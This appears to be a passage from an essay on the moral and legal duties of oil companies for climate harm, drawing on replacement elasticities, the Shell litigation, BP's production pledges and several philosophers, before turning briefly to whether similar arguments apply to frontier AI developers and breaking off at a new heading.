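Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and one company withholds a million. The price rises, so some customers buy less and some rivals pump more, until together they make up for the missing million. How much each side contributes depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which it changes the amount it buys or sells when the price rises by 1%.

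Call the elasticity of demand *d* and the elasticity of supply *s*, ignoring minus signs. If the price rises by *r* per cent, customers cut their use by *d* × *r* per cent and rivals raise their output by about *s* × *r* per cent. These must add up to the 1% that the company withheld, so *r* = 1 ÷ (*d* + *s*). The share of each withheld barrel that the world really goes without is therefore:

share = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

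With illustrative elasticities of 0.4 for demand and 0.6 for supply, the price rises by 1%. Customers use 400,000 fewer barrels a day and rivals produce 600,000 more, so world consumption falls by 0.4 barrels for each barrel withheld.

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Barrels the world goes without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | unlimited | 0 |

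The replacement claim is fully true only in the last row, where rivals will supply any amount at the current price. That could happen if OPEC targeted a price and raised output whenever another producer cut back. This is harder to believe in 2026, when the war has kept much of the Gulf's oil from reaching the market. Over a few months, though, drivers can't easily change their habits either, so a shortage of spare capacity doesn't guarantee a high share.

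Published estimates mostly fall between the extremes. In 2014, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that each extra barrel brought to market by Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada, would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. According to research that Milieudefensie's experts cited against Shell, if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels for each barrel cut from American production.

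In 2018, an American agency concluded that blocking Liberty, an offshore oil project in Alaska, would increase emissions because foreign oil from dirtier producers would take its place. But the agency had left out how the resulting higher prices would affect oil use abroad. A federal appeals court threw out the project's approval in 2020, partly for that reason.

Withholding oil does save less when the replacement is dirtier, though. A Norwegian barrel that takes 8 kg of emissions to extract, instead of the average 60 kg, emits about 473 kg in total. If average oil replaces 60% of it, withholding the barrel saves 158 kg, compared with 210 kg for an average barrel. The saving would disappear only if the replacement oil emitted nearly 790 kg a barrel, about 50% more than the average.

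These numbers change the conclusion about the $45 field. At an oil price of $70, leaving a barrel there gives up a gain of $25, because buyers must either do without oil that was worth about $70 to them or get it from rivals whose extra barrels cost about $70 to produce. If world consumption falls by only 0.4 of a barrel for each barrel left in the ground, the climate damage avoided at $100 a tonne is $21, not $52.50. The field is then narrowly worth developing, and stops being so only above about $119 a tonne instead of $48. It is still not worth developing at the EPA's $190, but the company can no longer say that every serious estimate leads to the same conclusion.

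The replacement claim also bears on Callahan and Mankin's results, because they compared the real world with one in which Chevron's emissions vanished and nobody took Chevron's place. If rivals had replaced 60% of its output, the heat losses that would not have happened without Chevron would be closer to $0.8 trillion than $2 trillion. This estimate is very rough, since rivals would have had a century to find more oil.

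Whether Heath would let the company use this argument depends on whether he wants firms to judge a barrel by today's market or by a properly regulated one, and that is unclear. In a properly regulated market, rivals would also pay for carbon, so the company couldn't count on them to replace its oil.

It is uncomfortable to cite other people's bad behaviour in one's own defence. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle is still at fault even if another buyer was waiting. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the harder example of an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons, knowing that a keener chemist will take it if he refuses. Williams thought the consequences alone couldn't settle what the chemist should do, because it also matters what each person personally does.

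The replacement argument is weaker for an oil company than for the chemist, because rivals would replace only part of its oil and need not be any worse than it is. Every company can also make the same argument about all the others. When one company withholds a barrel, world consumption falls by 0.4 of a barrel, but if all of them withheld one, nobody would replace the oil and consumption would fall by the full amount. So the replacement claim is partly a reason for all producers to show restraint together, which no company can bring about alone. Rival AI developers make much the same claim about each other.

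### *Milieudefensie v. Shell*

The most important court test of the replacement claim was a Dutch case against Shell. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by a net 45% between 2019 and 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024.

The judges rejected one of Shell's arguments, that only legislators should decide how much a company must cut. They said no Dutch or European legislator had declared that obeying the existing rules was enough. They held that companies like Shell have their own duty to limit emissions, even where no regulation requires it, because these companies contributed heavily to the problem and have the power to help solve it. This is a legal version of a beyond-compliance duty, though the judges based it on human rights and an unwritten standard of care in Dutch law rather than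 on efficiency.

But the judges would not put a number on the duty. The 45% was a world average for all sectors, and Shell sells no coal. If Shell supplied gas to a power station that used to burn coal, its own Scope 3 emissions would rise while the world's might fall. They then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, and found that the experts disagreed. Even after Milieudefensie recalculated the figures to a common base year, the cuts in oil by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7%.

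Roger Cox, Milieudefensie's lawyer, argues that the court should have used such a range to choose a target (Milieudefensie, 2026). His argument has considerable merit, because if every credible estimate calls for a cut of at least a quarter, uncertainty about the exact figure is a poor reason to set no target. But Shell disputed the recalculated range and said that the European Union's own climate package would reduce oil use by only 12%. A global figure also doesn't settle how much of the cut Shell should make, which depends on fairness as well as science.

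Shell's argument about replacement was limited to the fuel it resold. Only about a third of its Scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced itself, and the rest came from fuel it bought from other producers. The district court had let Shell choose how to comply, so it could have met the whole 45% target by reselling less. The original producers would have kept pumping, and other traders would have sold their fuel to the same customers.

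Shell's economic expert, Richard Druce, compared this to the 2001 bankruptcy of the energy trader Enron, which disturbed the oil market for only a few months. Milieudefensie replied that Shell would be much harder to replace because it owns tankers, refineries and storage and lends money to small producers. The judges disagreed because Shell could sell less fuel itself and still rent out its ships and tanks to whoever took over the sales. They concluded that nobody had shown the order would reduce emissions, so under Dutch law Milieudefensie lacked a sufficient interest in getting it.

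This argument is sound for resale. A trader that stops reselling oil doesn't reduce the supply, so the price need not rise and nobody has a reason to use less. The argument doesn't apply to drilling, and the judges didn't say it did. They accepted that rivals can make up for a cut in production less easily than a cut in sales, and thought it plausible that meeting the Paris climate goals requires limits on supply as well as demand. They said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty, but they didn't have to decide because the lawsuit asked only for percentage cuts.

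They seem to have been too quick to discount the American estimate of 0.2 to 0.6, partly on the grounds that a limit on a whole country is very different from a limit on one company. The share in the formula doesn't depend on how much oil is withheld. A small producer that leaves a barrel in the ground barely moves the price, but that small change reaches every buyer in the world, so the total response per barrel is about the same as for a large cut. Whether the oil stays in the ground matters more. If Shell gives up a licence and the government hands it to another company, that company could replace all of the lost production.

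Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Shell again argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Milieudefensie's *Climate Case Shell* (2026) reports that the claimants filed their final written reply in July. The court's Advocate General should publish an opinion by early 2027, and the judgment should follow in the second or third quarter of that year, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

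Milieudefensie has also started a second case, which demands that Shell stop drilling new oil and gas fields. Milieudefensie says Shell has a stake in 700 undeveloped fields. Shell's best argument from the first case would no longer work, because Shell couldn't comply with such an order by reselling less of the fuel that others produce. Shell would have to argue that rivals will replace the oil it doesn't produce, but by most estimates they would replace only part of it.

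### Whether restraint would ruin the company

Heath concedes that a firm that obeyed all of his constraints while its rivals ignored them would soon be eliminated, but he thinks it would still have a duty to obey them. His view depends on a distinction between a justification and an excuse, which he uses in a 2018 paper, *But Everyone Else Is Doing It*. Someone with a justification did nothing wrong in the circumstances, while someone with an excuse acted wrongly but deserves less blame, or none.

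Heath is right to treat competition as only an excuse for selling the $75 barrel, not a justification. Competition is supposed to push firms towards doing useful things, so pressure to do something wasteful is a sign that competition has gone wrong. A justification would let the company sell the barrel with a clear conscience and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Because the company has only an excuse, the farmer still has a complaint, and the company should stop as soon as the pressure lifts.

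An excuse also has to be proportionate to the harm. A Hungarian paprika maker facing bankruptcy because its rivals were adding paint might get some sympathy, but few people would excuse it for putting lead in food. The competitive pressure also has to be real, and oil companies face less of it than the paprika makers did. An honest paprika maker had higher costs than its rivals on every jar it sold. An oil company that leaves its least valuable fields undeveloped can still sell the rest of its oil at the same world price, or a slightly higher one. It will make less money and gradually shrink, but rivals can't undercut it on the oil it still produces.

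The best-known test is BP, which promised in August 2020 to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. This was the boldest such pledge by any major oil company, and BP then retreated from it twice. The figures below are in barrels of oil equivalent, which include gas, and leave out BP's former stake in the Russian company Rosneft.

| Date | BP's plan for output in 2030 |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 1.5 million barrels a day, 40% below 2019 |
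| February 2023 | about 2 million, 25% below 2019 |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million |

In 2025 BP also raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut planned spending on cleaner energy by more than $5 billion a year. Its chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said the company had gone "too far, too fast".

The gap between the first plan and the last is about 900,000 barrels a day. If it were all oil, it would emit around 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. With the illustrative elasticities, rivals would have replaced 60% of it, so keeping the pledge would have prevented about 70 million tonnes a year, or $7 billion of damage at $100 a tonne. That is an upper estimate, because BP had planned to reach its target partly by selling fields, as it did in Alaska in 2020, and the buyer of a field can keep producing oil from it.

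BP first weakened its target in February 2023, on the day it announced a record annual profit of nearly $28 billion, so the threat of ruin doesn't explain the decision. Oil had become much more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine, and keeping the pledge would have meant passing up some of that profit. This is a normal business reason, but under Heath's rules, firms should resist that temptation.

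BP had a better excuse for its second retreat. Its underlying profit had fallen to about $9 billion in 2024, its shares had lagged well behind those of Exxon and Shell, and Elliott Management, an investor known for forcing changes at companies, had bought a large stake. A company with a low share price risks a takeover, and the new owner might drill everything. But BP was still producing about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2024, not far below its 2019 level, so it gave up before it had made most of the cut. Poor returns on some of its renewable energy businesses had also hurt it. Investors punished BP's strategy as a whole, so the case is weak evidence of what producing less oil would have done on its own.

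Shell's experience suggests that a company can survive a large cut in output. Between 2019 and 2023 its oil production fell by 20% and its gas production by 28%, according to the Hague Court of Appeal, and the company remained very profitable. Like BP, though, Shell had sold some fields to other companies. ConocoPhillips bought its business in the Permian Basin of Texas for $9.5 billion.

It also matters that the pressure on BP came from shareholders who wanted higher returns, not from customers leaving for cheaper oil. That pressure may partly excuse Auchincloss, who could have lost his job, but it can't excuse the shareholders, who applied it and who, if von Kriegstein is right, are the first to bear the duty. An individual investor might answer that everyone else was selling BP and buying Exxon, which applies the same excuse to the owners instead of the company.

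### Whether an excused company must support binding rules

A company that pleads competitive pressure is saying, in effect, that it would hold back if its rivals had to. If governments then propose a rule that binds all of them, the company can't object that the rule would put it at a disadvantage. It might still lose a lot of money under a carbon tax, which gives it a profit motive to oppose one, but its excuse doesn't cover a loss that falls on the whole industry.

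Von Kriegstein asks such a firm only not to lobby against effective regulation. That seems too little, because the firm still has a duty to hold back and is excused only from what it can't reasonably do alone. It can support a common rule, usually at little risk to its survival. Oil companies also have few other options. Firms in some industries can agree on a voluntary code, but oil companies that agreed to produce less would be forming a cartel, and competition authorities in America and Europe would probably prosecute them.

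A carbon price applies to everyone who sells fuel in the market it covers, so the rule doesn't have to bind every producer in the world. That would be difficult, since governments own so many of them. Under the European Union's second emissions trading system, for example, suppliers of road and heating fuel will have to buy permits and can pass the cost on to customers. A litre of Saudi petrol will need the same permits as a litre of Shell's, so neither producer will have an advantage. But a country that closes its own oil fields can leave its companies worse off than foreign ones, so a company could reasonably ask for limits on drilling to cover more countries.

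An oil company can easily say that it supports a carbon price. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly recorded an Exxon lobbyist describing the company's support for a carbon tax as a useful talking point, because no such tax was likely to pass. Exxon disowned the remarks. A better test is what a company does when a real proposal might pass. In 2018 voters in Washington State rejected a carbon fee that would have started at $15 a tonne. BP, which said it favoured carbon pricing, had spent about $13 million on the campaign against the measure, arguing that it was badly designed and exempted several large polluters.

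The objection to the exemptions was fair, and a company needn't support every carbon policy. But $15 a tonne was far below the main estimates of the damage, and defeating the fee left the price at zero. A company that blocks a flawed rule should at least help pass a better one. BP did later support the state's cap-and-trade law, which passed in 2021. That makes its position more credible, but it can't blame only its competitors for the lack of a carbon price in Washington in the years between.

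## Verdicts based on harm, rights and reparation

By Heath's standards, if every government adopted a full carbon price, an oil company could sell whatever people would still buy. But a farmer in 2060 might lose a harvest to climate change anyway and receive no compensation, and some philosophers think the company would still be doing wrong.

### Shue and the Philippine inquiry

In 2015 Greenpeace Southeast Asia and other petitioners asked the Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines to investigate whether large fossil fuel and cement companies had violated Filipinos' rights by causing climate change. The Inquirer's *CHR report indicts fossil fuel companies for climate change* calls this the world's first inquiry into corporate responsibility for the climate crisis. In November 2018 the Oxford philosopher Henry Shue testified by Skype, at Greenpeace's invitation. His argument, in *Statement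 of Resource Person, Professor Henry Shue* (2018), runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to inflict severe harm on people when the harm is avoidable.
2. Carbon emissions from fossil fuels do severe harm, because they undermine people's rights to life, health and subsistence.
3. The companies have known this for decades.
4. They can avoid the harm by replacing their product or by making it safe to use.
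5. So they act wrongly if they go on selling it as before.

Premise 1 allows harm that is truly necessary. Shue's example is a surgeon who amputates a limb because nothing else will save the patient. But the amputation harms the same person it saves, whereas fuel for an ambulance saves one person and harms another. The example therefore doesn't show when one person's need justifies harming someone else, which an oil company has to know.

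Premise 4 is the most doubtful. A company can always end its own contribution by closing, but its customers may have nothing to switch to. Shue says companies may replace fossil fuels with safe energy, capture the carbon dioxide, or do some of each. Capture is less realistic for oil, because it works best at large sites such as power stations and most oil goes into vehicles. Companies have hardly tried to replace oil either. *From Big Oil to Big Green* (Grasso 2022) cites IEA figures showing that renewables and carbon capture received only 0.8% of the industry's capital investment in 2019. So companies could probably have avoided much of the harm if they had started decades ago, even though a hospital with a diesel generator can't do without oil this year.

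In *Responsible for what?* (2017), Shue adds that companies must stop exploring for more fossil fuels. He would presumably also want the company with the $45 field to leave it alone, whatever the price, unless its customers couldn't manage without the oil.

Shue treats a carbon price as a way to enforce this duty. A high enough price might push companies to change their product, but paying it wouldn't entitle them to keep doing avoidable harm. He also warned the commission that some companies were trying to use carbon tax proposals to escape responsibility for past damage.

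The commission's final report, published in May 2022, found that the companies' products had contributed 21.4% of global emissions, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. It also found that companies must check how their business affects human rights (due diligence) and provide remedies for abuses. It relied on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company has to respect human rights whether or not its government does.

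But the commission did not go as far as Shue. It called the companies' obstruction of climate policy and their deception about the science immoral. Roberto Cadiz, the commissioner who had led the inquiry, used the same word for both in *States, businesses have moral obligations to address climate crisis, CHR says* (2022). Neither finding implies that it is wrong for an honest company to sell oil. In 2019 the commission had announced that the companies were clearly morally responsible for climate damage, but that international human rights law did not make them legally responsible. It left it to countries to pass stronger laws, and thought victims might already have grounds to sue under Philippine civil law.

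The commission could investigate and make recommendations, but it couldn't order anyone to pay damages. It also heard mostly one side, because the companies had avoided taking part as of 2019, according to *Climate Change as a Business and Human Rights Issue* (Toft, 2019).

### Duties about the past and the future

Toft, a moral philosopher, separates two kinds of duty that the inquiry tended to conflate. A company's backward-looking duties, such as paying for damage, depend on its share of historical emissions, what it knew at the time, and what it did to reduce the harm. Its forward-looking duties depend on its power (how much it can change), its privilege (how much it gains from the present arrangement), its interest (what stake it has in a better one) and its collective ability (how well it can act with others). These four criteria come from Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher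 who wrote about the responsibility of people who buy clothes made in sweatshops.

An oil company founded in 2020 would have almost no duties based on its past conduct, but it could have large duties about the future if it were rich and well connected. ExxonMobil would have large duties of both kinds. Toft concludes that companies' moral duties go beyond respecting human rights and extend across national borders. The typology helps sort claims, but it doesn't quantify them.

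The political scientist Marco Grasso tries to be more specific. His argument, in *Climate Justice from Theory to Practice* (2023), has these main steps:

1. Companies may not harm people, and those that do so knowingly and avoidably must repair the damage and stop.
2. The fuel that oil companies sold caused a large share of the world's emissions.
3. They knew about the harm, had alternatives, and mostly carried on. Some also obstructed climate policy.
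4. They grew rich from it, so they are able to pay.
5. So they owe reparation for the past and must remove carbon from their business.

Step 3 depends partly on solar power. At the end of the 1980s, American oil companies owned or controlled the largest share of US solar panel production, and Grasso argues that they could have developed the technology instead of drilling. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because solar electricity was still very expensive in 2010 and for most of this period it couldn't power a lorry or a plane. The companies could have sped up the change, but they couldn't have replaced their main product in 1990.

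Grasso calls the two duties in the conclusion reparation and decarbonisation. For reparation, he rejects ordinary compensation because it is almost impossible to work out which emissions harmed which person. He prefers disgorgement, which means giving up the gains from a wrong without having to identify its victims. After the Second World War, for example, the money from selling art that the Nazis had stolen from Jews who left no heirs went into a fund for Holocaust survivors. Oil companies would similarly give up their profits since the 1992 Rio climate summit, after which Grasso thinks ignorance was no excuse.

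Disgorgement is simpler than compensation, but the amount owed depends on profit and has little to do with the damage. A barrel that costs $45 to produce and sells for $70 yields a profit of $25, less than half of the $52.50 of climate damage at $100 a tonne. A barrel that costs $20 and sells for $93 yields a profit of $73, which is more than the damage. A company that lost money would owe nothing, no matter how much oil it sold.

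The money would go first to the people most vulnerable to climate change. Grasso would also use it to help workers who lose their jobs as the industry shrinks, though the industry's emissions may not have harmed them. He admits that this goes beyond repairing climate harm but defends it as a way to make the scheme acceptable.

The duty of decarbonisation covers the fuel a company sells as well as its offices and rigs. A company must either close or switch to products such as renewable energy, and those with the largest cumulative emissions must cut fastest. Grasso doesn't want them all to close at once, because that would leave them no money for reparations and would hurt pension savers. This creates an awkward incentive, since some of the money for victims of past emissions may come from selling more oil while the companies wind down.

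### How demanding the duty is

Shue and Grasso assume that a company can have moral duties of its own, separate from those of its managers and owners. Schwenkenbecher (2018), in *Why Business Firms Have Moral Obligations to Mitigate Climate Change*, defends this assumption and builds an argument on it:

1. An organised group can have moral duties if it faces morally significant choices, can judge them, and controls which one it takes.
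2. Firms meet these conditions, because their members can bring moral reasons into the firm's decisions.
3. Like anyone else, a firm has a duty not to cause avoidable harm.
4. Avoidable emissions are harmful, because together they do great harm even if each firm's share is tiny.
5. So firms have a duty to cut their avoidable emissions, even at some cost to profit.

The duty is *pro tanto*, meaning a more important duty can outweigh it. Schwenkenbecher's examples include saving energy, buying renewable power and helping employees use public transport. Such measures cost most firms fairly little. An oil company could adopt all of them and barely change its effect on the climate, because its customers' emissions are much larger than its own.

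Schwenkenbecher also asks what a firm should do if others don't act. Derek Parfit argued that people must contribute to a common effort when they believe enough others will, even if each contribution makes no difference. This condition excuses everyone when few are contributing. Schwenkenbecher therefore argues that a firm must act if it believes enough others are likely to join it. A famous company that cuts its emissions publicly is more likely to meet this condition than a small, unknown one.

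An oil company doesn't need the amendment. If it leaves a barrel in the ground, the world burns perhaps 0.4 of a barrel less, even if no rival follows its example. The damage avoided is tiny for each victim, but the total is as real as if it would all have fallen on one person.

Hormio asks less of companies than Schwenkenbecher does. Hormio (2017), in *Can Corporations Have (Moral) Responsibility Regarding Climate Change Mitigation?*, starts by treating a company as part of a wider system that includes governments, customers and other firms. A company is responsible for its products as well as its factories, within reasonable limits. But it can't be expected to make the most climate-friendly product possible if doing so would put it at a serious disadvantage. A company that can become carbon-neutral without losing competitiveness arguably should.

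This is a reasonable rule for a bakery, which can buy renewable electricity and still sell bread. For an oil company, making the main product carbon-neutral might eliminate most of the profit, so the rule seems to require the least of the companies that do the most damage. Hormio could answer that an oil company should at least give up the fields that contribute least to its profits. Shell's example suggests that a company can produce much less and survive.

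In a note, Hormio considers whether companies have a duty to act as if governments had regulated emissions, which is close to the most plausible reading of Heath. Hormio finds the idea interesting but says it needs a reason why companies should care whether the market is well governed. Heath's reason is efficiency. Someone who thinks the real problem is the farmer's lost harvest could accept the same duty for a different reason, but would also want to know whether the farmer gets any of the money.

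Stephanie Collins goes further than either Schwenkenbecher or Hormio. In *Corporations' Duties in a Changing Climate*, she argues that large corporations have weighty and demanding duties to cut their present and planned emissions and to offset their past ones. She focuses on corporations partly because it is hard to show that one person's emissions make a difference. In her view, corporations' duties create duties for their members, including managers, shareholders and ordinary employees. Even outsiders may have to press a corporation to do its part.

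The cost of offsetting for an oil company depends on whose emissions count. BP produced about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2024. If all of that had been oil, extracting it with average emissions would have released about 53 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, and the total including refining and burning would have been about 460 million. At $100 a tonne, offsetting extraction alone would cost about $5 billion, and offsetting the total would cost $46 billion. BP's underlying profit that year was about $9 billion, enough to offset extraction but not the rest. These costs are for one year only, and Collins's duty covers the past. Grasso distrusts offsets altogether and describes companies' promises to buy them as a way of laundering their reputations.

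### Whether the benefits of oil count in its favour

Defenders of oil companies can reply that fossil energy has done enormous good, including for people whom climate change now endangers. A Filipino family that lost its roof in a typhoon may also have reached a hospital in a petrol ambulance and eaten rice grown with fertiliser made from natural gas.

In *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021) point out that emissions have positive externalities as well as negative ones. A warmer climate can lengthen the growing season in cold countries, reduce heating bills and open Arctic shipping routes. The gains are much smaller than the losses, however. They cite a model of 25 regions in which only Canada and Russia gain overall by 2060.

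They propose that polluters first compensate the people they harm, then collect the unearned gains their pollution gives others. Suppose a company's emissions do $100 of damage to a farmer in the Philippines and give a farmer in Canada a $10 larger harvest. The company must first pay the Filipino $100. It should then receive the $10 from the Canadian, who did nothing to earn it. If the company refuses to compensate the Filipino, the Canadian should send the $10 to the Philippines instead. A Canadian who planted new crops to suit the warmer weather may keep the extra profit from doing so, because otherwise people would have less reason to adapt.

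On this view, a company can't subtract Canada's gain from what it owes the Filipino. The proposal also gives the company no credit for supplying cheap energy, because it covers only the benefits of a warmer climate. Customers who benefited from the energy have already paid for it. Similarly, a shop whose lorry knocks down a neighbour's wall must still pay for the wall, even if the neighbour has bought good food there for years.

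A better version of the reply is based on economic growth. Cheap energy helped pay for schools, roads and medical research, and the farmer in 2060 will inherit some of the benefits without having bought any oil. If the farmer is better off than they would have been in a world that never used oil, it is harder to say that the oil industry as a whole has harmed them.

But in recent decades the companies could have sold less oil without stopping entirely, starting with the oil that people valued least. A company often gains more from selling that oil than the buyer does, and probably very little of either gain reaches a farmer in 2060. The growth argument is a good reason not to have shut down the industry overnight in 1992, but it is a poor defence of selling the oil that people valued least.

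### What early emitters could have known

Shue accepts that ignorance would have been a plausible excuse in the first half of the twentieth century. Opinions differ about the years after that. The commission chose 1965 as the latest date at which the industry could claim ignorance. That year, President Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers warned that atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise by close to 25% by 2000. Within days, Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, described the warning in a speech to its members.

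This is strong evidence that American oil executives had heard about the danger. It is weaker evidence about companies elsewhere, and the scientists said only that the change "may be sufficient" to affect the climate noticeably and couldn't yet predict the effects. A responsible company should therefore have started to investigate in 1965, but it seems harsh to blame it as much for that year's sales as for those of 1995. Hormio suggests a sliding scale that starts in the 1970s, with little blame for most companies' past emissions. But companies that spread misinformation or lobbied against climate treaties may owe compensation, because they used their power to delay everybody else.

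How much the companies owe depends on the date from which their responsibility starts, but they would owe a lot even from a fairly late date. According to evidence that the Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines accepted, the companies' emissions caused about 16% of the warming between 1880 and 2010, and their emissions after 1980 alone caused about 10%. So more than three fifths of their contribution came from the last 30 of those 130 years. Companies also cannot plead ignorance for oil they sell in December 2026.

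### Whether a ban on harm would close most industries

Almost every industry harms somebody. According to Hormio, the business ethicist Norman Bowie argues that people accept deaths from cars, planes and bridges because these things are so useful. Carmakers don't have to build the safest car possible if hardly anyone could afford it. Other industries also harm the climate. Livestock produce 14.5% of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions, according to a UN estimate that Hormio cites, so a strict ban on harm would apply to dairy farmers too.

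Shue's principle forbids only avoidable harm, but dairy farmers could avoid harm by growing beans instead. The principle therefore needs a limit on how much people must give up to avoid harming others. If that limit is reached when avoiding the harm costs more than the damage, Shue's view becomes a version of Heath's.

A different limit would compare people one at a time. Suppose a million passengers each save $10 on a flight because the fuel has no carbon price, and a hundred families each lose a farm worth $50,000 because of the emissions. The passengers save $10 million and the families lose $5 million, so adding up gains and losses favours the flights. But no passenger would lose more than $10 by giving up the saving, while each family loses its livelihood, so the flights are wrong when we compare people one at a time. An ambulance's emissions would still be allowed, because its patient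 would lose even more without it than any one family.

This avoids a ban on all industry, but it may still be too strict. Cars also bring small conveniences to many people and death to a few. Most people at risk of a road accident use the roads themselves, so they get something in return, while many of the people most at risk from climate change have used very little fuel. That seems a good reason to treat oil differently from cars, though not a complete one, since some pedestrians never drive. Endörfer and Larue's severe-harm constraint has the same difficulty.

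### The verdicts compared

Not all of these writers answer every question directly, so some entries in the table are what their premises seem to imply.

| View | Is it wrong to keep selling at today's prices? | Would a full carbon price make it permissible? | Does the company owe compensation for the past? | Does the duty hold if rivals do nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | No, if the company is honest and obeys the law | Already permissible | Only if the law requires it | There is no duty to hold back |
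| Stakeholder theory | Depends on the balance of interests | Depends on the balance | Possibly | Yes |
| Heath | Yes, for oil worth less than its full cost | Yes | Not on grounds of efficiency | Yes, but competition may excuse a breach |
| Endörfer and Larue | Probably, if the burdens are severe and unjustifiable | Only if no such burdens remain | Unclear | Yes |
| Shue | Yes, if the harm is avoidable | No | Probably | Yes |
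| Philippine commission | Undecided, but obstruction is wrong | Undecided | Yes, for human rights abuses | Yes |
| Toft | Yes, if it violates human rights | Not by itself | Yes, depending on emissions, knowledge and efforts | Yes, as a shared duty |
| Grasso | Yes, unless the company is phasing oil out | No | Yes, from profits since 1992 | Yes |
| Hormio | Only if the company could afford to do more | Mostly | Mainly for misinformation and lobbying | Only as far as competition allows |
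| Schwenkenbecher | Yes, for avoidable emissions, unless a stronger duty outweighs this | Not by itself | Unclear | Yes, if its example may influence others |
| Collins | Yes, without large cuts | Not by itself | Yes, by offsetting | Probably |
| Mintz-Woo and Leroux | Yes, while victims receive nothing | Yes, if victims receive compensation | Yes | Yes |

Nearly everyone except Friedman would condemn at least some of today's sales. The sharpest disagreement is about the carbon price. Someone who cares only about efficiency wants a barrel to go to the buyer who values it at $120, because that exceeds its full cost of $88, and doesn't mind whether the carbon revenue goes to flood victims or a motorway in Texas.

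Someone who judges by harm or rights asks whether the victims agreed to the loss or were compensated for it. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. Most people think the hiker did nothing wrong but should pay for the furniture. If the hiker paid the government instead, the owner would still have a complaint. Similarly, it may be right to burn the ambulance's fuel, but the people it harms may still have a claim to compensation.

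Mintz-Woo and Leroux come closest to a compromise, since they assume that emitting is permissible and object only to leaving others with the cost. They want polluters to pay the full cost and the victims to receive the money. With that change, many of the $120 sales would satisfy both sides. But money can't make up for some losses. If a family dies in a flood, a cheque to somebody else doesn't compensate them. A company also can't ask people born in 2060 for permission today. Shue would still ask whether the company could have avoided the harm, and for a weekend flight it probably could have.

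A theory of rights may sometimes be more lenient than Heath's. A poor household might have only $75 to pay for a barrel's worth of cooking fuel. By Heath's test, the sale is wasteful because the full cost is $88. But Schwenkenbecher mentions a distinction between luxury and subsistence emissions, and if subsistence is a basic right, the household has a much better claim to the fuel than a rich tourist who would pay $120. An oil company that imitated a carbon price would sell to the tourist and turn the household away.

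## Which verdicts apply to AI developers

The claim against frontier AI developers is that they lawfully earn money from work that exposes the public to a risk of catastrophe and don't pay for that risk. If the claim is true, most of the arguments about oil have a counterpart for AI, though some are weaker because the harm from AI is uncertain.

AI developers are clearly seeking profit. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a news report that large American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, which they wouldn't do without expecting a return. People disagree more about whether the risk is real, and the law determines how much of it developers pay for.

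### How strong the evidence of risk is

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave anonymous estimates over three rounds and could revise them after reading one another's reasons. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, a 21.5% chance. Five of the risks stayed above 10% even if companies and governments adopted practical safeguards.

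These figures are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. More than a million deaths counted, but so did $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified, since Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, estimated its losses at $125 billion. The 24 risks also overlap, and they include unemployment and environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The study is good evidence that many specialists expect serious harm, but it provides little evidence about the chance of human extinction.

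The heads of the leading AI companies have voiced the more extreme worry themselves. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25%. Both signed an open letter about extinction risk that May, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These public statements will make it much harder for AI developers to plead ignorance than it was for Exxon, whose chief executive publicly dismissed climate projections while the company's own scientists were making accurate ones.

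The leaders' warnings may also serve their companies' interests. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others, and a warning that a product might end the world is also a claim about its power. So the warnings are better evidence of what the leaders know than of how large the risk is.

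Economists would expect companies to do too little about such a risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that when an unsafe product injures people who never bought it, the injury is a negative externality, so the company will probably spend less on preventing it than the public would want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, also lists market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that comes late, spreads widely or is hard to trace, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

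Their example of such a market failure is fake intimate imagery, whose victims suffer harm that the software's price doesn't reflect. They don't apply the argument specifically to catastrophes, but it seems to fit those even better, because nearly everyone harmed by one would be a third party to any particular sale.

### People who reject the premise

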